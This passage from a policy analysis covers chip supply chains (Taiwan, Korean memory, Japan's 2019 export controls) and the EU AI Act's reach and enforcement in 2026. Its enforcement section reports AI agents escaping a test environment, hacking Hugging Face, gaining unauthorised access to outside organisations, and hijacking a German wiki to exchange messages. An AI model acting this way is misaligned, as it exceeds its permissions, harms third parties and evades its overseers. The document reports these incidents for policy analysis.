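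The second argument has become stronger as AI has grown. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Few of these could have been made without Taiwan, though not all were imported from there. Losing these imports would severely harm American AI companies and their investors.

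Needing Taiwan's chips doesn't commit the United States to fighting for them, however. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns Americans against letting this dependence trap them. Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that making half of its own chips would leave the United States better able to defend Taiwan. Taiwan has good reason to worry that the United States would instead care less about the island once it had enough factories of its own. According to *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026), $11 billion in American weapons for Taiwan was on hold when Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026.

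The shield also gives Taiwan little to bargain with. If the shield deters an invasion, it does so because an invasion would stop chip production whether or not Taipei wanted that. Taipei would have to choose to carry out a threat to withhold chips from the United States, so the threat would work only if Washington believed that the Taiwanese government would harm its own economy.

Taiwan seems very unlikely to choose an embargo. American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and its factories use American equipment and software. The wider economy depends on the same customers. Iannone (2026), in *Taiwan’s ‘AI shield’ needs ASEAN*, notes that AI servers were set to make up two-fifths of Taiwan's exports in 2026, and that a few American cloud companies' spending plans had boosted the whole economy. An embargo would damage Taiwan immediately and antagonise the one country that might defend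 it.

Taiwan's government presents its position in much friendlier terms. In November 2026 Lin wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was an "indispensable" partner and on America's side. The State Department responded by welcoming TSMC's latest investment in Arizona, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). That investment would reduce US dependence on Taiwan.

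### What Washington obtained and what Taiwan kept

Trump has repeatedly accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry. In March 2025, while Trump was threatening tariffs on chips, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. That autumn Lutnick proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips Americans use. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her negotiators had never agreed to this and wouldn't.

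The United States and Taiwan reached an investment deal in January 2026, which the U.S. Department of Commerce describes in *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. They reached a trade agreement in February, which the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative covers in its *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

| Subject | What the United States obtained | What Taiwan obtained or kept |
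|---|---|---|
| Investment | At least $250 billion from Taiwanese companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | The right to review TSMC's large foreign investments |
| General tariffs | Taiwan will reduce or remove 99% of its tariff barriers | A rate of 15% on most goods, down from 20% |
| Chip tariffs | A reason for Taiwanese chipmakers to build in America | Duty-free quotas for companies that do |
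| Purchases | Planned purchases of $84.8 billion in energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029 | – |
| Technology | Advanced fabrication and packaging in Arizona | The newest processes, at least for now |

The $250 billion total overstates how much new investment the deal secured. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal* notes that it includes the $100 billion TSMC had promised in March 2025. If TSMC's July 2026 pledge also counts, TSMC accounts for $200 billion of it. TSMC might also have built some of these plants without American pressure. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the July pledge to demand from American customers, but he was unlikely to complain about the tariffs in a joint announcement with Lutnick.

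Washington wants its chip quotas to move Taiwanese production to the United States. While a Taiwanese company is building an American factory, it can import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. Once the factory is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. With the finished plant at full capacity, it could supply American customers with 50,000 wafers a month duty-free, 40% of them made in the United States. To avoid tariffs on all its American sales, a company would need to make in the United States about 40% of the chips it sells to American customers.

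For now this matters little for AI, because the most important imports are exempt anyway. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, but exempted chips for American data centres. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reports that a review that could end this exemption was due on 1 July and was still unpublished in late August.

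Washington wanted to tax foreign chips but exempted those its AI industry needed most, which may be the best evidence that Taiwan's position influences American policy. But the exemption protects American cloud companies as much as TSMC, and Taiwan did not need to make a threat to get it. The general US tariff on Taiwanese goods is 15%, no better than the rate that the EU, Japan and South Korea negotiated.

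Taiwan's promised advantage on future chip tariffs is also rather insecure. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026) says Taiwanese chips will get the most favourable treatment under Section 232. However, International Trade Insights, a legal blog, notes that the February agreement doesn't mention Section 232 tariffs. The promise appears in the January memorandum and the American fact sheet.

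Washington has since added more pressure. In July 2026 it imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, including Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, because it judged their bans on goods made with forced labour inadequate (Hsiao 2026, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*). In November it proposed a further tariff of up to 15% on Taiwan, with an alternative of up to 25%. The proposal exempts chips and servers, according to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* ("US Section 301 exemption list: quick notes on 14 Taiwanese companies"). A hearing is due in January 2027, and Taiwan's cabinet says it is confident the existing agreement will hold.

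Taiwan's most valuable success has been keeping the centre of the industry at home. After TSMC's July announcement, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The government has some legal power to do so, since TSMC needed approval from Taiwan's investment reviewers to put $20 billion into a new Arizona factory and packaging plant (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026). The reviewers approved the investment, so it is unclear how firmly the government would resist if Washington asked for the newest technology too.

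### Taiwan's restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has openly tried to use chips as leverage against South Africa, a much weaker country. South Africa doesn't formally recognise Taiwan but has long hosted its representative office in Pretoria, the administrative capital. In 2024 South Africa told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it downgraded the office to a commercial one. Taiwan saw Chinese pressure behind both decisions.

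On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need permission to send 47 kinds of chips and related products to South Africa, starting in 60 days. Two days later it suspended the rule, saying South Africa had asked for talks. The rule never affected a shipment, and South Africa had not agreed to restore the status of Taiwan's representative office there. South Africa had also pointed out that it supplies metals chipmakers need, such as palladium.

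Taiwan risked little by making the threat because South Africa buys few chips directly from it. The threat was weak for the same reason, since most Taiwanese chips reach South Africans inside phones, cars and computers assembled elsewhere. The restrictions may have got Taiwan a quicker reply than ordinary diplomacy would have, but it's hard to credit them with more than that.

The episode shows that Taipei has the legal means to restrict chip exports for a diplomatic purpose. Dutch law, in Boekestijn's reading, would not allow the Netherlands to do the same with ASML. Taiwan has difficulty finding a country that is important enough to be worth pressuring but unable to retaliate.

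### Why memory limits the supply of AI chips

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. To produce each word or part of a word, a language model has to read most or all of its active parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose these take up 100 gigabytes. With eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each supplying one terabyte a second, a processor could read them 80 times a second. With ordinary memory supplying half a terabyte a second in total, it could read them only five times a second. Serving many users together allows each reading to be used for all of them, but a processor with ordinary memory would still be idle much of the time.

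TSMC seals the memory into the same package as the processor, so manufacturers can't add a missing stack later. China illustrates how much a memory shortage can limit production. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, by Li, Anderson and colleagues, cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that China had bought 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run short and make only about 300,000 in 2026, compared with more than 5 million if it had unlimited memory. The 300,000 forecast may have been too low, because Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would be enough for up to 800,000 processors, at two dies each. Even then, memory would be limiting Huawei's output considerably.

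SK Hynix and Samsung together had 83% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026. Micron, an American company, had nearly all the rest. If South Korea stopped its exports, the United States would still have a domestic supplier, but Micron's output is about a fifth of the two Korean companies' combined output.

Ordinary memory is easier to replace because its makers follow common standards. Kim, who used to work at SK Hynix, recalls that its chief executive didn't want too large a share of some customers' orders, so that those customers would have other suppliers to fall back on. HBM is less interchangeable because each maker has to prove that its stacks work with each new processor. Samsung spent more than a year trying to meet Nvidia's requirements for one generation of HBM before it succeeded in 2025.

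### How the 2026 memory shortage affected Seoul

The AI boom left all three companies short of capacity and sold out, so buyers could not switch to another supplier. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer space as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, so making more of it reduced the supply of memory for phones and computers. Li and colleagues report that prices for advanced HBM had risen more than 50% in a year by late 2025.

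The memory shortage should have been a good time for Seoul to bargain. American buyers would have paid most of any tariff on Korean memory, and any interruption in supply would have slowed construction of American data centres. The shortage may help explain why Washington was slow to impose broad chip tariffs, though officials also worried about the price of electronics.

South Korea nevertheless spent the year asking for exemptions. Under a deal first announced in July 2025, it had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Thompson Hine's *White House Announces Details on U.S.-South Korea Trade Deal* (2025) lists chips among the sectors covered. In return, Washington cut its tariff on Korean cars to 15% and said it intended to give Korean chips terms no worse than those it offered to any similarly large exporter. But in September 2026, Lutnick said chipmakers that did not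 build in the United States should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The News International's *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (2026) reports that South Korea was still discussing chip investments and possible exemptions with Washington that month.

By December the Trump administration was threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they expanded American production. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that American trade officials had pointed out that South Korean companies held more than 70% of the market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. Washington treated that share, which Seoul might see as a bargaining advantage, as a reason to move factories to the United States.

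The companies have some bargaining power of their own. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm cancelled two memory plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, after struggling to get American permission to send equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. Lee doesn't call this retaliation, and a company might hesitate to spend so much during a licensing dispute. If Solidigm meant to pressure the American government, it had no obvious success.

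South Korea would struggle in a longer dispute with the United States, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix have large plants in China, including the Dalian factory, that need American equipment. In August 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permissions that had let the companies import this equipment, and said it didn't intend to allow expansion or upgrades at the plants. It could therefore let them become obsolete without taxing Korean chips. South Korea also relies on American troops to deter North Korea.

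Washington will need Korean HBM for several more years. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion packaging and research centre in Indiana, but doesn't plan to mass-produce HBM there until the second half of 2029. The shortage probably helped South Korea avoid worse terms, but there is no sign that Seoul used it, or tried to use it, to gain a say over American AI policy.

The United States has used Korean memory to hold back China's AI industry. In December 2024, it announced controls on HBM sales to China that also applied to foreign manufacturers. According to Li and colleagues, Samsung sold China an estimated 7 million stacks in the month before the controls took effect. China later reportedly asked the United States to loosen them during trade talks. Korean companies made the memory and lost the sales, but China had to negotiate with the United States over the controls.

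### Japan's controls on chip materials, 2019–2023

In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens. The dispute is a test of how quickly a rich country with a strong chip industry can replace such inputs.

South Korea's Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans forced to work for them during Japan's colonial rule. Japan said a 1965 treaty had settled these claims. On 4 July 2019 it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of the three materials, a process that could take 90 days. In August it also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations. Japan denied retaliating for the ruling and said it was worried about South Korea's export controls, but few people in South Korea believed this.

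The table gives Japan's share of South Korean imports, from Korean trade figures. The categories are broader than the exact grades that Japan restricted.

| Material | Use | Share in 2018 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | 42% | 8% |
| Photoresist | Coating wafers before lithography | 93% | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible screens | 45% | 33% |

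South Korea quickly replaced most of the hydrogen fluoride it bought from Japan. These imports fell 86%, from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. LG Display had stopped using the Japanese product in its Korean factories by October 2019, and the Korean company Soulbrain could make a very pure liquid form in large quantities by January 2020. Korean firms already knew how to make less pure grades, and their customers suddenly had a reason to help them improve.

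Photoresist was much harder to replace because suppliers adjust its chemistry to a particular manufacturing process, and chipmakers test it for a long time before they risk valuable wafers on it. Samsung got around the controls by obtaining some from a Belgian plant partly owned by the Japanese company JSR, but this did not end the dependence on Japanese technology. The American company DuPont agreed to make photoresist in South Korea, and a Korean firm developed its own version for EUV machines, but Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022.

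Samsung and SK Hynix avoided any major interruption to production. They had stocks of the materials, and Japan approved its first photoresist shipment about a month after the controls began. The dispute therefore shows how South Korea responded to the risk of losing these materials, but not how long its factories would have lasted without them.

South Korea retaliated by taking Japan off its own list of trusted trading partners and complaining to the World Trade Organization. It also threatened to end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, but backed down under American pressure. Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and cars. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost a large part of their Korean business.

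The controls ended in March 2023, after a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed to pay the victims from a Korean fund. The settlement was close to what Japan wanted, since its companies didn't have to contribute, but the change of president explains it better than the controls do. Yoon had come to office hoping to repair relations, and the previous government had endured the controls for almost three years without giving in.

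Japan's experience supports the objection that a supplier can lose a chokepoint by using it. The evidence is clearer for hydrogen fluoride than for photoresist, where three and a half years of trying to replace Japanese supplies made only a modest difference. A government choosing which input to restrict would learn more from how long customers take to test a replacement than from its country's current market share.

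The dispute also shows that a supplier can make such a threat while putting little of its own revenue at risk. South Korea's chip exports were worth about $127 billion in 2018, roughly 1,900 times what it paid Japan for hydrogen fluoride. Japan's position in materials is more like China's in rare earths than the Netherlands' in lithography, because Japan could do great damage by giving up fairly small sales. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) also lists the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and Tokyo Electron as the leaders in materials and wafer-processing equipment.

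### Which of these positions provides leverage?

Measured against Dylan's conditions for leverage, the three economies compare as follows:

| Position | Could the United States replace it soon? | What would an embargo on America cost the supplier? | Could the supplier withstand American retaliation? | What could it still withhold from China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's fabrication and packaging | No | Most of TSMC's revenue | No | Mostly older or less powerful chips |
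| South Korean HBM | Only partly, through Micron | A large share of its chip exports | Not for long | Ordinary memory |
| Japanese photoresist | Probably not for several years | Fairly little in direct sales | Not for long | Photoresist and some equipment |

None of the three has convincing leverage over the United States. Taiwan has the strongest product but is the least able to withhold it. Japan probably comes closest, because an embargo on photoresist would cost it little at first and American chipmakers would need years to find substitutes. But Japan depends on the United States for its defence and much of its trade, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea would be among the first hurt. Japan's government would need a far more serious grievance than an interruption in access to an AI model before it imposed an embargo.

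Taiwan and South Korea can't use their best products as leverage against China, because American rules already forbid selling them there. Japan has more left to withhold. Washington persuaded it to restrict exports of some chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Park (2026) notes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that officials and companies in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation. Japan could seriously damage Chinese chipmakers by cutting off photoresist, but China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, so the threat would be most credible as a response to Chinese coercion.

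These positions have been more useful for limiting what Washington takes. The United States has exempted the chips its data centres need from tariffs, and Taiwan has so far refused to divide production equally and has kept its newest technology. Dependence on Asian suppliers gave American officials a reason to be careful, even though nobody threatened an embargo. This has helped Taiwan a good deal, but it has not changed how American companies develop AI.

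## Setting rules that AI companies follow worldwide

The European Union has tried to shape how American and Chinese companies develop AI by regulating what they sell in Europe, which doesn't require withholding anything from the United States or China. A company that meets the EU's rules in Europe may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere.

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply an EU rule worldwide even though no other government requires it, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Apple, for example, put USB-C ports in iPhones sold around the world after the EU made them compulsory. Other governments may also copy the rule, which is the de jure effect. Brazil's 2018 data protection law closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The de facto effect can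 lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already meets a strict EU rule has reason to want its domestic rivals to face it too.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

1. The market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave.
2. The regulator has the expertise, staff and legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is usually legal in other markets too.
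4. The rules apply to something that can't move away. Investors can shift capital to another financial centre, but European consumers stay in Europe.
5. Companies can't cheaply make one version of the product for Europe and another for everyone else. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

A company might obey a rule in Europe because the market is large and the regulator is competent, but still sell a different product elsewhere. It will follow the rule worldwide only if doing so costs less than making separate versions of the product.

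Some invented numbers show what this means for AI. Suppose a developer earns 100 in Europe, and complying there costs it 10. It can keep a separate European version at a cost of *s*, or apply the rule everywhere and lose *g* in sales or progress outside Europe. It will apply the rule worldwide only if

*g* < *s* and *g* < 100 − 10.

| Rule | Cost of a separate European version (*s*) | Cost of applying the rule elsewhere (*g*) | Developer's best response |
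|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse certain requests | 50 | 20 | Apply the rule worldwide |
| Filter certain answers | 5 | 20 | Filter them only in Europe |
| Wait a year before release | 5 | 200 | Wait only in Europe |
| Remove an ability that customers pay for | 120 | 150 | Leave Europe |

Companies are most likely to follow a European rule worldwide if they can't easily limit it to Europe and applying it elsewhere costs them little. This is discouraging for a government that wants to slow AI development, because companies could easily limit a delay to Europe and would find it expensive to extend.

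### What the AI Act and its Code of Practice require

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Developers of GPAI models must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models that carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model has to:

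- evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

These duties are quite general. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after long consultation with companies and outside experts, fills in the details. Its chapter on safety and security sets out roughly this process:

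1. The developer writes a framework describing how it will assess systemic risks and how much risk it will accept.
2. For each model, it considers at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its framework.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, or restricts or postpones the release.
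5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, then monitors the model's use and reports serious incidents.

The developer must also assign people inside the company to oversee, own, monitor and independently check each risk, and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

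The Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question a lax limit, but there is no fixed level of danger at which every company must stop. A company that signs therefore accepts a demanding procedure but may still disagree with the Commission about which models are too dangerous to release.

By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers didn't sign either.

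A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act and has to find another way to show that it complies. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Code has limited legal force even for signatories, because following it helps them demonstrate compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The Commission used to have the power to make a code valid for everyone, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, removed that power in 2026.

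### Which rules apply in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed some of the Act's best-known provisions but did not change the duties for general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) gives the Omnibus's starting date as 27 July 2026. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

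| Rule | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| The same duties for models already on sale before that date | 2 August 2027 | No |
| The AI Office's powers over model developers | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling users about chatbots and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
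| Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No, postponed |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No, postponed |

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for model developers during the first year they applied. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

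*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' phase"; 高, 2026) lists taking a model off the European market among the AI Office's new powers. That may worry a large developer more than a fine.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility for AI products whose developer also made the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office can therefore supervise both a chatbot and the model behind it without needing 27 national regulators to agree.

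### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained in a Euractiv interview that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, "EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices").

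It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none, although the requirement to publish one had applied for a year. This suggests the law alone was not enough to make them comply.

The October inquiries concerned more serious incidents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) ("AI attacks"). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

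Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers cited a research exemption, and the Act does exclude research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if it began only after the dangerous work was over.

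If the companies win this argument, they could train and test a dangerous model in California without answering to the AI Office until they decided to sell it in Europe. The EU would then have some control over AI products but very little over AI development.

OpenAI has also filed an incident report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki in the spring and using it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

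These reports and replies are the most direct signs that the Act is influencing developers, but they don't show a change to a model, a safety test or a release. OpenAI's watermarks come a little closer to showing such a change. The company signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content and has reportedly extended its marking systems to audio. The timing fits the new rules, although OpenAI already marked other kinds of output and may have planned the extension anyway.

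It is even harder to tell whether the Code has changed how developers test for serious dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety practices matched the Code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but that doesn't show the Code caused those practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Better evidence would be a company adopting a test it had previously rejected, or postponing a release because the AI Office objected to its report.

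### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's ideas to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread both through companies and through other governments' laws. They thought the effect on companies was particularly likely for large American technology firms selling systems the Act calls high-risk.

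That prediction remains untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung also worked from a 2021 draft that had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Applying the same conditions to today's frontier models gives mixed results.

The EU is a large market, with about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and the main American developers sell there. But companies have withheld some AI products from Europe, and the US government has threatened trade retaliation against EU digital rules, so how a developer responds to those rules does not depend only on its European sales.

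The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

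The office can consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, and METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, has a contract to advise it on measuring loss-of-control risk. Since 10 August, an implementing regulation has set out how developers must give the Commission access to their models and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A small staff can do a lot with these powers if it chooses a few important cases, but it would struggle to check every claim developers make about new models, especially as companies release them so often.

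The EU's rules are strict compared with other countries'. The only near equivalent in Schwab and colleagues' sample is South Korea's, which has a training-compute threshold ten times higher and applies only to models that also meet capability and severity criteria. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the EU's systemic-risk duties but fall outside Korea's. However, the EU's strictness consists of requiring more procedure, since the Code doesn't prohibit any particular capability.

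Whether an AI developer can avoid EU rules by moving depends on which activity the EU is regulating. The AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a model in Europe, so a developer can't escape it by putting its headquarters in San Francisco. But the developer can train models, test them and use them for its own research elsewhere. The EU has strong leverage over sales because European customers stay where they are. It has much less leverage over a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use, which is where some of the greatest dangers might arise.

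### Can a company comply only in Europe?

The dispute over divisibility concerns whether people outside Europe would benefit from the Act's safety rules. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing positions.

Christoph (2026) thinks AI rules will spread less easily than the GDPR did. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that accompany it. European customers might get full risk assessments while others get the minimum their own laws require. Running two levels of disclosure is cheap because the main expense is the model, which the company has already paid for.

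Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code of Practice would become a worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures act on the model itself and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

The two disagree less about frontier models than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for these models, accepting that rules on reducing risk might eventually force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies the requirements early enough. Developers make many decisions about data and training long before release. If a requirement arrives after those decisions, they are more likely to add a filter for Europe than to retrain the model.

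Christoph's contrast with data protection is also slightly overstated. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so the law would not cover them. Companies can sometimes separate customers legally even when they all use the same technology.

Neither position holds for the whole Code, because its measures differ in how easily a company could confine them to Europe:

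| Measure | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version of the model |
| Protecting the model from theft | No, because someone could steal a copy from any location |
| Testing the model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because the results apply wherever it sells the same model |
| Filtering users' requests and the model's answers | Yes, by checking where users are |
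| Reporting to the AI Office | Yes |
| Postponing a release | Yes |

Iradukunda is right about the measures at the top of this table, and Christoph is right about those at the bottom. Some of the most valuable measures for people outside Europe, such as protection from theft, are hard to limit to Europe. But if tests show that a model is too dangerous, the developer could still filter or delay it only in Europe and release it elsewhere.

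But developers don't always choose the cheapest option. During the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody, and its new filter then applied worldwide. A rule based on location would be easier to apply selectively, but running different safeguards in different countries adds complexity and can look bad, because a company that has admitted a model needs a safeguard in France will have to explain to Canadians why they don't have it.

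A worldwide minimum would also be only as good as the limits companies set for themselves under the Code. It would not cover Meta or the Chinese developers unless they adopted similar practices for other reasons.

### What other governments have copied

Schwab and colleagues' study is useful for judging the de jure effect. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers examined the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU and three of its larger partners in AI policy, Britain, Japan and South Korea. They recorded each relevant provision separately and noted whether it was binding and whom it applied to. They looked at four subjects:

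- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and checking developers' claims
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting violations
- reporting serious incidents.

When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too, which lets them distinguish a country without a rule from one nobody had checked. An outside expert reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

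Model evaluation is the clearest example of how few AI provisions are binding. Of the 136 provisions on this subject, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. The study's summary omits the Korean provision and describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with such a duty. In the places the study covers, no developer outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

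Governments that have borrowed from the EU's AI Act have mostly taken its categories of high-risk use, and none has adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Chile's bill follows the Act closely, but universities, businesses and civil society groups all opposed it at hearings, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form. Similar bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have not passed either. Switzerland has written very little AI law of its own. The study's expert reviewer thought this was because it relies on the EU Act, which applies beyond the EU's borders. If other countries do the same, the EU's rules may affect them without appearing in their own laws.

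The 22% figure probably understates how much some governments can influence companies. A Japanese interviewee said companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal status. In Chile, shopping chatbots began identifying themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. But these cases involve firms that sell to the government or deal directly with local customers, so they are weak evidence of whether a ministry in Tokyo could persuade OpenAI to change how it trains a model. Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

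The researchers chose the study's jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe all middle powers. They left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. They also based their four subjects partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they might under another scheme. These limits probably don't hide a large group of binding duties on frontier developers, but they make the ranking of countries less reliable than the overall pattern.

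### Leicht's criticism and the replies to it

Leicht argues that middle powers can't restrain the companies developing AI, so they should regulate how it is deployed. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the AI Act has faltered after repeated delays, and the EU's political will to enforce it against leading developers is fragile. The US government regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, so it won't accept foreign limits. Earlier European rules spread partly because few politicians outside Europe paid attention to them, and AI gets too much attention for AI rules to spread the same way.

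The criticism about delay is only partly right. Lawfare notes that postponing the high-risk rules did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule, and the office used them within three weeks. It has since questioned two of America's most important AI companies about incidents in their laboratories.

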